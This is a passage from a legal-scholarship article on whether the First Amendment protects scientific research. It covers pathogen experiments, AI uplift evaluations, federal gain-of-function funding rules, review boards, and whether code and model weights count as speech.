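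In the running example, the recording cases support protection for the team when it drafts questions, saves the model's answers and scores the novices' work, but much less when it handles cultures. A statute against "collecting data on what AI models reveal about pathogens" would look like Wyoming's, while a rule about who may handle live cultures would look more like the passport rule.

### Producing knowledge as the thing protected

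Ram's own theory does not require an experiment to express anything or to be a step towards publication. She argues that the main accounts of free speech share a concern about governments skewing the range of knowledge available to people. Theorists value speech because voters need information, because open argument exposes error, or because people need material to think with. On any of these accounts, a government that prevents a discovery does much the same damage as one that censors it afterwards. For example, research on gun violence might show that letting people carry guns openly saves lives or that it leads to more deaths, and a legislature that could ban the research would never have to confront either finding.

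Ram limits this to science, which she defines as the systematic collection and rigorous testing of empirical data, with the aim of adding to shared knowledge. Private tinkering and a terrorist's attempt to develop a virus both fall outside that definition.

Her test works as follows:

1. If a rule controls the content of scientific speech, such as a paper or a talk, ordinary strict scrutiny applies.
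2. If a rule controls the experiment, the court applies the four *O'Brien* conditions with one change. The government's interest must be unrelated to suppressing *the production of knowledge*, where *O'Brien* speaks of suppressing expression.
3. A rule that aims to stop people finding something out is presumptively invalid. A rule that aims at harm done by the research itself is presumptively valid, and needs only a reasonable fit with its purpose.

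The same ban can therefore pass or fail depending on the reason for it. Ram discusses proposals to outlaw cloning human embryos for medical research. Some members of Congress feared that the research would teach people how to clone babies. A ban adopted for that reason fails because it tries to keep people ignorant of the technique when the state could ban the cloning of babies directly. Other supporters worried about the women who would supply the eggs, since extracting eggs is painful and sometimes dangerous. The South Korean researcher Woo Suk Hwang had obtained more than 2,000 eggs from 129 women, at least one of them a junior member of his team. Ram thinks a ban adopted to protect these women would probably survive, even though stricter consent rules would interfere with less research.

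Ram then applies the test to a compulsory ban on dangerous pathogen research. The government has the power to legislate, and its interest in health and security easily counts as important. But if officials fear that someone will misuse the results, their purpose is to keep people from knowing them, and the ban fails the third condition. She thinks it would also fail the fourth, because suppression rarely works. One of the two H5N1 teams was in the Netherlands, where an American ban would not apply. A rule restricting such work to high-containment laboratories would pass, because it addresses infection and escape.

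She allows two exceptions. If the government could lawfully stop publication of the results, it could also stop the research, because a prior restraint on publication is harder to justify. A ban might also survive if the knowledge had only destructive uses. She thinks such knowledge is very rare but notes a possible example from the federal biosecurity advisory board: moving a gene that makes one organism deadly into an unrelated virus that spreads through the respiratory tract. The board saw no public health benefit in that, since nature was unlikely to produce the combination.

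I find the theory persuasive on why experiments matter to free speech, but the test is easier to evade than it looks. Legislators who want to ban a ferret experiment usually fear both an accident and misuse. A state could argue, as in *TikTok*, that it would have passed the ban because of the risk of accidents alone. Ram concedes that identifying a legislature's purpose is not straightforward, but answers that courts manage it in other areas of constitutional law.

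The test applies more strongly when a project poses no physical danger. A team that only types questions into a model cannot infect anyone, so the state cannot justify a restriction by the risk of an accident and must explain what it fears people will learn.

Ram's test also differs from the case law it adapts. Failing *O'Brien*'s third condition normally leads to strict scrutiny, which the government survived in *Humanitarian Law Project*. A state could therefore still argue for restricting a particular experiment if it had good evidence that the experiment would give attackers a usable weapon. The Dutch team's work also doesn't show that every ban is futile. Some of these experiments are possible in only a few laboratories, and a delay of several years might be worthwhile.

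### No right to research as such

Barry McDonald, writing in the *Emory Law Journal* in 2005, and Keane both favour a narrower approach, under which there is no free-standing right to do research but courts should review rules that burden scientific expression. McDonald interpreted expression broadly. In a passage that Ram quotes, he included a scientist receiving information from someone willing to give it, recording her observations and writing up her conclusions, as well as publication. This matches the recording cases fairly well and avoids the cake problem.

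It also leaves open the possibility that worried Robertson, that a legislature could ban the physical experiment without mentioning a notebook. McDonald's discussion of cloning suggests how he would separate genuine bans on conduct from disguised restrictions on speech. He asked whether the harm would occur "regardless of whether the discoverer alone performed these acts" or others learned the technique too. If the virologist never told anyone what she found, an infected technician could still carry the virus home, so the case for a rule against that danger does not depend on communication. But no stranger could copy her method, so a ban justified by the fear of copying looks like a restriction on speech imposed before she speaks.

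James Weinstein would leave more to elected officials. In *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science*, he proposed asking whether a restriction truly implicates fundamental individual rights or mainly concerns general social welfare, which the political process can settle. Most limits on science seem to mainly concern social welfare. For example, judges have no special ability to decide how much risk of a laboratory escape a city should accept in return for a possible vaccine, which is a question about everyone's safety. Legislators can hold hearings, fund studies and change the rule when the evidence changes. If every restriction on an experiment became a constitutional case, judges would spend their time second-guessing safety standards they don't understand.

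That is a good argument for deference on ventilation and protective clothing. It is weaker when a restriction keeps voters from getting the information they need to judge it. If a state bans studies of whether AI models help people make weapons, its citizens cannot easily find out whether the ban was wise or whether they need a stronger law. Weinstein's question can account for this, because a ban meant to keep the public uninformed arguably implicates individual rights. So he and Ram would probably agree about the gun study. They would probably disagree about the ferret research, because there the state has a plausible safety reason and also dislikes what people might learn.

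### Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio

The lawsuit over visas for social media researchers, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), tested the government's claim that research is only conduct. Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia set out the facts. In May 2025, the State Department announced that it would restrict visas for foreign officials who censored Americans. In December, it told consular officers to search the work histories of applicants for skilled-worker visas for jobs in fact-checking, content moderation or "trust and safety", and to pursue a finding of ineligibility if they found any. It also acted against five people, including the heads of two coalition member organisations. One of the two had published research on hate and disinformation, and the other's group had rated news sites for disinformation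 risk.

The government's claim that it was targeting behaviour depended on a link to foreign censorship. Radsch reports that at the hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyer said the people affected had worked for or with foreign governments, and that someone with no such connection who merely advocated content moderation had "nothing to fear". But the government could not link any of the private researchers to a foreign state's use of power. When pressed on this, the lawyer said he lacked the full records of the five cases and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by them.

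Boasberg rejected the argument about conduct, citing *Chiles* and *Humanitarian Law Project*. The department had treated reports, petitions and advocacy as grounds for excluding people, and he wrote that in such cases "the expression is the act". He found that the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint, because it threatened researchers whose work favoured more moderation of online content, while foreigners who called for less faced no comparable threat.

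The opinion is most useful to the debate about research for what it says the First Amendment covers. Boasberg cited *Branzburg* to show that the amendment protects gathering information as well as publishing it, and he extended that protection to work "before publication, in the candid exchange among researchers". Some of the coalition's foreign members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking publicly, and the coalition had suspended its in-person events in the United States. He counted these losses as First Amendment injuries to the coalition itself.

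He limited his conclusion to the activities "in this record", which were mostly studying platforms, writing, petitioning and talking. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who force American platforms to suppress speech. He did not choose between strict scrutiny and the more deferential standard that the government wanted in immigration cases, because he thought the policy would probably fail both. He also did not rule on any individual's visa or deportation.

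In October and again in November 2026, at the coalition's request, the court clarified its order suspending the policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* page, which the coalition's lawyers maintain, lists filings up to 4 November and shows no appeal. Tagliasacchi and Snyder point to a similar ruling in *AAUP v. Rubio*, where a court found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by seeking to deport foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian advocacy.

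### Punishing a conclusion and limiting a procedure

A ban on an experiment would be harder to challenge than the visa policy because it would apply whatever the experiment found. Under the visa policy, a researcher's legal position depended on which side of a debate the work supported.

Suppose a state fines researchers for reporting that a model helped novices, as in the earlier example of a viewpoint-based rule. If two teams ran identical trials and reported their results, only the team that found the model helped would be fined. If the state instead required a certified laboratory for any trial in which novices handle live cultures, both teams would have to comply, because a spill is equally harmful whatever the trial shows.

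The fine would also bias the published evidence. If ten teams run honest trials and six find that the model helps, the fine may keep those six from publishing. Readers would see only the four reassuring studies and might reasonably conclude that the model is safe. The certification rule might reduce ten trials to five, which is a real loss, but it gives no team a reason to publish one result and suppress the other. A court should still look at whom such a rule covers. If the state required certification only of teams that test AI models, and let microbiology classes teach the same techniques without it, the rule would begin to look like Minnesota's tax on newspapers.

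The hypothetical statute that bans testing whether an AI model helps untrained people produce a listed pathogen falls between these two. It applies whatever the answer is, so it isn't the kind of viewpoint discrimination Boasberg found, but it does single out a question. Robertson would protect the choice of question, and Weinstein would probably leave the matter to the legislature. Under Ram's and McDonald's approaches, the outcome depends on what harm the state says it is trying to prevent.

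The state's best reason is that the trial itself trains people. Novices may leave the laboratory with new skills even if the team publishes nothing. Experts already know these techniques, so preventing the training does not obviously suppress new knowledge. This reason would support limits on who takes part and what they practise, but not a ban on the team questioning the model at a desk, where there are no novices to train. To defend that ban, the state would have to argue that the public, or would-be attackers, should not find out what the model can do.

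## Funding conditions and laboratory rules

American officials control dangerous biology by deciding who may hold certain organisms, refusing to fund certain experiments, and requiring a committee's approval before researchers experiment on people. These controls are easier to use than a law against acquiring certain knowledge, so officials seldom have to defend such a law. The controls mainly regulate conduct. Grant conditions are the most likely to restrict speech as well, because a scientist who wants the money may have to accept terms that Congress could not impose on everyone.

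### Select-agent rules

The federal government lists several dozen pathogens and toxins as *select agents* because they could seriously harm people, animals or crops. The list includes Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Congress tightened the controls in 2002, the year after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people.

Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must first register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. Some groups are exempt, such as hospital laboratories that find an agent in a patient's sample. The FBI checks the people who will have access. These rules apply even to a private company or a hobbyist who has never taken federal money. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without registering is a crime that carries up to five years in prison, and officials can also impose civil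 fines of several hundred thousand dollars.

Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval for a few experiments, such as deliberately making a listed bacterium resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. The requirement applies whether or not the researchers plan to publish, so a free-speech challenge would probably fail for the same reason the bookshop's did in *Arcara*.

The select agent rules control material rather than knowledge. They cover genetic material that can produce an infectious listed virus, but not the same sequence printed in a journal. An AI model that can explain how to grow anthrax is not a select agent. Registered laboratories must protect some information, such as inventories and access records, but this requirement does not control their findings.

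### The grant policy from 2024 to 2026

No federal statute generally bans experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The government restricts them mainly as a funder, through agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy on federally funded research with dangerous biological agents. It covered certain experiments on listed pathogens and toxins, and work that might create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. University committees had to assess the risks, and a federal department also had to review work on potential pandemic pathogens before funding it. Projects could go ahead if reviewers thought the benefits justified the risks, and institutions that broke the rules could lose current and future grants. COGR, an association of research institutions, expected university committees to have many more projects to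 assess.

The 2024 policy treated computational models more leniently. It encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee work that might produce a model directly enabling someone to design a new agent or an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), in which he blamed the previous administration for insufficient oversight. On 7 May, NIH withdrew its instructions for applying the policy and stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In June it gave institutions twelve days to search their projects for such work, according to the dates in Elliott (2025). NIH's notice, as quoted by the University of Maine, also suspended support for "unfunded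 collaborations/projects".

The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but it took more than fourteen months. The current text is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bars federal money for research with a biological agent if the research meets both of these conditions:

- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent.
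- It could result in "significant negative societal consequences".

The ferret experiments with H5N1 would probably meet both. Research that might produce one of the outcomes can still receive funding, but only after an independent federal body reviews it and concludes that it falls outside the ban. The 2024 policy relied mainly on lists of agents, whereas the new one can apply to any agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*.

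The policy applies to agencies, researchers who receive or apply for federal life-science funds, and institutions that receive them. Before applying, a lead researcher must state in writing whether the project falls within the policy's definitions. If funded work unexpectedly becomes dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new life-science funds for up to five years. Recipients must also confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording exposes them to liability under the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss.

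Agencies were still working out how to apply the policy in late 2026. In one place the policy gives them 120 days to issue guidance, and in another, 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described NIH's requirements as pending. So at the start of December, the July policy was in force, but the projects NIH had flagged were still paused under the 2025 order. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the dispute, reports 40 such projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

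### Where the grant policy reaches information

The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". The policy does apply if researchers propose to build what the software designed. For domestic work, restrictions therefore begin when researchers move from designing an agent to making it, which is a sensible place to separate information from physical risk.

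That distinction is less clear in other parts of the policy. The definition of "significant negative societal consequences" includes an "information hazard", meaning harm that spreading accurate information could cause. An agency could therefore refuse to fund an experiment partly because readers might misuse the results, even if a leak from the laboratory was very unlikely.

The safety plan for research that needs federal review also addresses publication. Its safeguards include "disclosure to journal publishers ahead of manuscript submission and other information sharing management". The policy doesn't give officials a general power to veto papers, and it only suggests that journals adopt their own reviews. But an agency could negotiate a publication restriction into a particular plan, and a researcher who accepts the funding must follow the approved plan.

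*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, lists "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among the policy's effects. It also says the government does not intend to impede researchers' ability to conduct or publish research. Officials could honour both statements by restricting only a few operational details, but the text does not require this.

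### What the government may ask in return for money

Nobody has a constitutional right to a research grant, but courts limit the conditions the government can attach to one. Under the doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, the government may not always require someone to give up a right in return for a benefit. Without this limit, it could use grants to pay researchers not to say things it had no power to prohibit.

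In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, 5–4, a rule that barred clinics from using federally funded family-planning projects to counsel patients about abortion as a method of family planning or refer them for abortions. The Court reasoned that the government had chosen to pay for one activity and not another. Clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programmes that they funded themselves.

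In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a funding condition 6–2. Congress had offered money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad but required most recipients to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The groups feared that this would alienate some of the people they were trying to help. The Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for but could not use it to control what the groups said outside the programme. The clinics in *Rust* had remained free to express their own views outside the funded programme, but a group that adopted this policy could not contradict it even on its own time.

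The Court admitted that this line is hard to draw, because officials can always redefine a programme to include the condition they want. In 2020 it also held that the groups' legally separate foreign affiliates had no First Amendment rights abroad. A foreign laboratory with an American grant could face the same obstacle if it challenged a limit on its speech.

#### "Do not run this experiment with our money"

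If NIH refuses to pay a virologist to make a flu virus spread more easily between ferrets, the refusal is almost certainly valid under *Rust*. NIH is choosing which research to fund, and she can look for another funder. Even if officials are worried only that readers will copy her method, they have not forbidden her to discover or publish it.

The government has less freedom when it chooses between viewpoints. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court gave officials considerable room to judge artistic merit, but suggested that they could not use subsidies to punish disfavoured views. Fourteen plaintiffs raise a similar issue in a pending lawsuit, claiming that NIH censored research by reviewing and cancelling grants. One says officials asked her to remove references to her study's possible effect on public policy, according to a Guardian report relayed in UA.News' *In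 the US, scientist removes cash payments from HIV study*.

A grant condition is harder to classify when it covers work the grant does not fund. Under the July policy, the virologist's university must report dangerous gain-of-function research even when someone else funds it, and the government "strongly" encourages the university to prevent such work. If NIH went further and cut off funding to any university that allowed the experiment, whoever paid for it, the government would be using its grants to control work it did not fund. This looks like the problem in *Alliance for Open Society*.

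The university might still lose. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, the law-school recruiting case, the Supreme Court held that a funding condition cannot be unconstitutional if Congress could impose the same requirement directly. If infecting ferrets is only conduct, Congress could probably ban it, so it could also use grants to discourage it. *Alliance for Open Society* would help the university only if the First Amendment protected the experiment itself, which no Supreme Court decision has established. That decision would help colleagues much more if NIH had tried to stop them from writing about the experiment.

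#### "Let us review your paper first"

Stanford researchers faced that condition in *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), which a federal trial court in Washington decided a few months after *Rust*. Stanford wanted a contract worth about $1.5 million to study an artificial heart device. The government insisted that the researchers get an official's approval before publishing or discussing preliminary findings. Stanford refused, and the government gave the contract to another university.

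The government relied on *Rust*, arguing that it could set the terms of work it paid for. Judge Harold Greene disagreed and held that the clause violated the First Amendment. A clinic in *Rust* could talk about abortion outside the funded project, but the Stanford researchers could not discuss their preliminary results anywhere without approval, even on their own time. He also thought the standards for refusing approval were too vague. One ground for refusal was the danger that people would draw "erroneous conclusions" from early findings, which could apply to almost any preliminary result.

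The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is strong. It fits well with *Alliance for Open Society*, decided 22 years later, because both conditions controlled a person's speech beyond the funded work. It also has support in *Rust*, where the Court said that universities are so important to free expression that vague or overbroad funding conditions on their speech may be invalid.

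A government lawyer would answer that a narrower clause could survive. An agency might ask for thirty days' notice to check for patentable inventions or classified information, with no power to stop the paper for any other reason. It could also require secrecy from a researcher who receives classified information from the government. The Supreme Court enforced a promise of prepublication review against a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), but he had held a position of trust with access to secrets, unlike a virologist who creates her own data in a university laboratory. Her university might also lose export law's exclusion for fundamental research if it accepted the clause.

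Vagueness may be the best argument against the publication terms in the July policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the policy's wording will complicate decisions about what the government will fund. One of them is Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist. According to Huxiu, he thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, says it is meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

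In *Finley*, the Court tolerated vague criteria because the government was acting as a patron, so an artist who guessed wrong would only lose a subsidy. That reasoning is less convincing for the July policy, because its consequences look more like punishment than a patron's refusal to fund. A virologist who misjudges an "information hazard" could lose her funding for five years, and might face a fraud suit if the government thought she had knowingly lied in her written statement. The government could probably still use vague criteria to choose which experiments to fund, but a vague limit on publication would be harder to defend.

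A researcher with a good constitutional argument may still struggle to recover a terminated grant. In August 2025, the Supreme Court indicated in an emergency order that challenges to NIH grant terminations probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. Harvard Medical School notes that new NIH awards also carry a term that lets the agency end them, as far as the law permits, if they no longer serve its priorities. A scientist who depends on renewals may therefore agree to soften a paper even if no one invokes a formal condition.

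### Review boards for human subjects

Researchers who experiment on people usually need approval from an *institutional review board* (IRB), a committee of at least five members that includes a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The rules grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US public health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease.

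The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on human-subjects research, applies when an agency that has adopted it conducts or pays for the research. Researchers generally may not begin until a review board has found that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will give informed consent. Institutions often apply the same process to privately funded work, and Maryland law requires it. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for most drug and device trials, regardless of who pays for them. The usual penalty for violations is loss of funding or of permission to do the research. In 2001, federal officials briefly suspended nearly all federally funded human research at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study.

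Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The New Censorship* (2004) that institutional review boards license speech. He compares them to the officials who decided what English printers could publish in the seventeenth century. Under the federal definition, research must aim to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", so a person who can question strangers out of curiosity may need permission to ask the same questions for a study. Hamburger thinks the government has used grants to impose a prior restraint that it could not have imposed directly.

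This argument resembles the one that succeeded against Wyoming's data-collection law in *Western Watersheds*. The argument is strongest for interviews and surveys, since asking a question and writing down the answer involves little besides speech. If a board forbids a sociologist to ask police officers about corruption because the answers might embarrass the department, its decision is hard to call anything but censorship.

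Defenders of the boards reply that the boards regulate how researchers treat their subjects. An injection is equally dangerous whether or not the doctor publishes the results, and the state may require consent to it. The research purpose matters because it creates a conflict of interest. A doctor treating a patient is supposed to act for that patient's benefit, but a researcher may expose someone to risk for the benefit of others.

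The reply is convincing for medical experiments. Under the Common Rule, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research, such as effects on public policy, as research risks. A board reviewing a laboratory trial of novices may ask whether a participant could become infected or understands the consent form, but it is not supposed to reject the trial because a terrorist might read the paper. In this respect the Common Rule is further from controlling knowledge than the July policy is.

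Federal revisions that took effect in 2018 and 2019 also removed part of what Hamburger objected to. They excluded journalism, biography and oral history from the definition of research, and widened exemptions for many interviews and surveys. The revised rule mostly regulates treatment but can still operate as a speech licence in marginal cases. A researcher whose study consists entirely of conversation could bring an as-applied challenge without threatening oversight of drug trials.

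### Conditions on federally funded AI research

Officials have so far placed few restrictions on purely computational biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of barring funds for it. The administration's new interagency group could eventually recommend stricter measures. If an agency adopted a stricter funding condition, a court's ruling on it would depend on how the agency wrote it.

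An agency could almost certainly refuse to fund uplift evaluations, whether because it thinks the trials train dangerous people or because it prefers to spend the money on defences. Under *Rust*, researchers could still run the same study with a foundation's money. The agency would have a First Amendment problem if it funded such studies but cancelled the grants of teams that found a model dangerous, because funding would then depend on the researchers' conclusions.

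Suppose the agency withdrew all grants from any university whose staff asked an AI model about pathogens, whoever paid for the work. For the ferret experiment, the government could rely on *FAIR* and on its own power to ban dangerous conduct directly. That argument is weaker here because questioning a model looks much more like speech than infecting ferrets does. If a court treated the questions as speech, the condition would face the objection that succeeded in *Alliance for Open Society*.

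A clause requiring official approval before a team publishes its prompts and test results would have the same defect as the clause in *Stanford*. The government might defend a narrower clause that withheld only working instructions for making a listed pathogen and gave officials a short deadline to object. But even that clause would control the researchers' speech outside the grant, so the government would need evidence that the particular details are dangerous.

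The government has more control when it supplies the sensitive material. If an agency lends a team classified test questions about pathogens, it can require the team to keep them secret. That requirement does not by itself entitle the agency to suppress the finding that a commercial model answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly, unless the score itself would reveal something classified.

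## Code, model weights and model outputs

The code and model weights published with a research paper can inform readers, as the paper does, but they can also make a computer perform tasks. A testing script sends questions to a model and records the answers. Model weights become a working copy of the model when loaded with the right software onto a powerful enough machine.

American courts first had to decide whether code is speech in cases about ordinary software. Programmers write *source code* in a language that a trained person can read. Another program usually translates it into *object code*, the instructions that the machine carries out, which people seldom read. Three appeals courts ruled in such cases between 1999 and 2001. Krause (2026), a judge on a fourth appeals court, reviewed their reasoning in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a dispute about files for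 printing guns.

### Encryption programs and locked DVDs

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export law required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it. The department refused permission for both the source code and a paper describing the method (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

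Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit appeals court in 1999, by two votes to one. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state hypotheses exactly, test them and let colleagues check the results. It took no position on object code, because it had no evidence that people used it to express anything. The dissenting judge considered source code a building tool, even when academics share it to show what they have built. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the dispute ended before a larger panel ruled, so the opinion is not binding precedent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, still describes the case as a landmark that established code as speech.

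*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned the same export rules. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and it did not ask how people used Junger's code. It compared a program to a musical score, which most people also cannot read. A judge would consider what the program could do when weighing the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules would pass.

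In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), Eric Corley had posted a program that decrypted DVDs, which federal copyright law forbade. The Second Circuit said that whether code is speech depends on whom the programmer is addressing. Commands to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense, a message to the program's user may or may not be, and code that one programmer shows another is speech, whether it is source code or object code. The court still upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned, as in the draft-card case *O'Brien*, that the ban applied to the program's capacity to unlock a disc, whether or not anyone read the code.

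Orin Kerr, a law professor, criticized *Junger* on the ground that everything conveys information about itself. He argued that the best way to explain how a new padlock works is to hand someone the padlock, and that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery. If the First Amendment covered everything that can teach, it would cover all conduct. Krause adopted this objection 26 years later.

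### The printable-gun case

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. New Jersey's attorney general ordered it to stop in July 2018. That November the state made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. The company and a gun-rights group sued, arguing that all computer code is speech.

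Writing for three judges of the Third Circuit, Krause agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to presume that it does. Whoever claims protection has to show that the particular use of the code that a rule burdens communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose or use falls outside the First Amendment altogether. Judges should decide by considering:

- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code;
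- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- what the code is for;
- what it communicates, if anything.

On this view, the musical score is a bad comparison because playing or composing music is always expressive, while a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. Krause compared code instead to aeronautical charts. Earlier courts had treated a chart as a product, like a compass, because a pilot relies on it without engaging with anyone's ideas.

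The company also cited the sentence in *Sorrell*, the pharmacy-records case, that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause dismissed it as a remark the Supreme Court had not needed to make, because the justices had struck down Vermont's law even while assuming that the records were a mere commodity. The ruling against Wyoming in *Western Watersheds* relied on the same sentence, so a scientist who claims that her dataset is speech now has a harder argument in New Jersey than in Wyoming.

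The plaintiffs lost because their complaint lacked necessary facts. They listed file formats and topics but did not explain which files the statute covered. A text file about federal gun law is obviously not a printing instruction, and the judges could not tell whether "files concerning" the pistol were printable designs or a history of the weapon. The plaintiffs also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value without explaining how anyone used one to convey an idea. They had declined the trial judge's offer to let them add such facts.

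The Third Circuit therefore did not choose a level of scrutiny or hold that printable gun files are unprotected. A plaintiff who supplied the missing facts might get further. An AI laboratory challenging a similar law there should name the file, identify who reads or studies it, and describe what they learn from it.

#### The petition to the Supreme Court

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), ask the Supreme Court to resolve a conflict between the Third and Sixth Circuits. They describe it as a disagreement about when a judge should consider the code's function. Under the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger*, a judge first accepts that source code is speech and considers its function later, when the government has to justify the restriction. In the Third Circuit, a judge can end the case because of the code's function before the government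 has to justify the restriction under free-speech law. They also cite *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit wrote that every appeals court to consider the question had treated code as speech.

Krause openly rejected the reasoning in *Junger*, so the conflict with that case is real. But the broader consensus is less solid than the petition suggests. The *Bernstein* majority relied on evidence of actual use, the *Corley* judges excluded commands to a computer entirely, and in *Green* the government had conceded the point. The company might still have lost in the Sixth Circuit, because *Junger* was about source code, and Krause noted that design files may not fit neatly into either of the old categories.

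Blackman and Flores report that two weeks after the decision, a federal trial judge in Florida adopted its five-factor test in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and refused temporary relief because the pleadings did not contain enough facts to apply it.

The petition, No. 26-184, was still pending at the start of December 2026. According to the Supreme Court's docket page, *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The justices might take the case without addressing code, because the petition raises a separate dispute over whether the lawsuit belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

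### The dispute over model weights

Model weights fit the old categories badly. They are produced by an automated training process, not written line by line by a person. The process adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and no one can read the result the way a programmer reads source code.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, argues that these facts put weights outside the First Amendment in most cases. He was responding to a comment to the federal government, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which had warned that export controls on publishing weights might be unconstitutional. He compares a few lines of Python that define a toy model, which a beginner can follow, with the list of numbers inside it, which even a skilled engineer cannot interpret without running the model or analysing it by computer. People distribute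 weights mainly so that machines can act on them.

He made the argument again with two other law professors in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They defended SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed, that would have required developers of the largest models to rule out certain catastrophic capabilities or take precautions against them. They argued that model weights fail the *Spence* test for expressive acts because they aren't designed to convey a particular message and nobody who looked at the numbers would understand one.

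One objection is that raw scientific data, such as a seismograph trace, are also unreadable to most people, yet a ban on publishing earthquake records would look like a restriction on speech. Rozenshtein replies that scientists use the trace to describe the world, while people use weights mostly to make a computer do something.

Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. Courts can apply intermediate scrutiny to laws about algorithms, as in *Corley*. But a language model's weights encode a huge body of human writing, and developers choose what goes into it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select and rank posts, the Supreme Court described compiling other people's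 speech as expressive. Paradis thinks the same principle protects compiling a model. A model trained on Fox News transcripts will differ from one trained on MSNBC's because the editors' choices differed.

He does not think model weights lose protection because they are unreadable. The pits on a compact disc are unreadable too, yet the First Amendment protects the song. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny to laws that target the size, development or release of language models. His argument does not extend to a model trained on protein folding, which he assumes gets whatever protection scientific data get. So it might protect a chatbot that explains virology but give no special protection to a specialised tool for designing proteins.

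The argument about curation is persuasive against a law that interferes with curation, such as a ban on training models on the writings of a state's critics. The state could hardly defend that ban by pointing out that people can't read the resulting weights. The argument is much weaker against a rule that applies whatever the training data were. The comparison with a compact disc is also weaker than it looks, because decoding a disc returns a song that somebody recorded, while running a model produces sentences that nobody wrote. Paradis acknowledges that models abstract far more than ordinary compression does, but sees no reason in existing doctrine why that should matter.

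Rozenshtein's account also leaves out some researchers who study weights directly to find out how a model represents a concept, and who share the weights so that colleagues can check the finding. Kerr would compare this to taking the padlock apart. But the *Bernstein* majority gave weight to peer review, and the Third Circuit's factors include who receives the code and for what purpose. A team that publishes a small model with a paper about its internal structure could probably plead the kind of facts that Defense Distributed did not. This would be much harder for a company that uploads its main model so that customers can run it.

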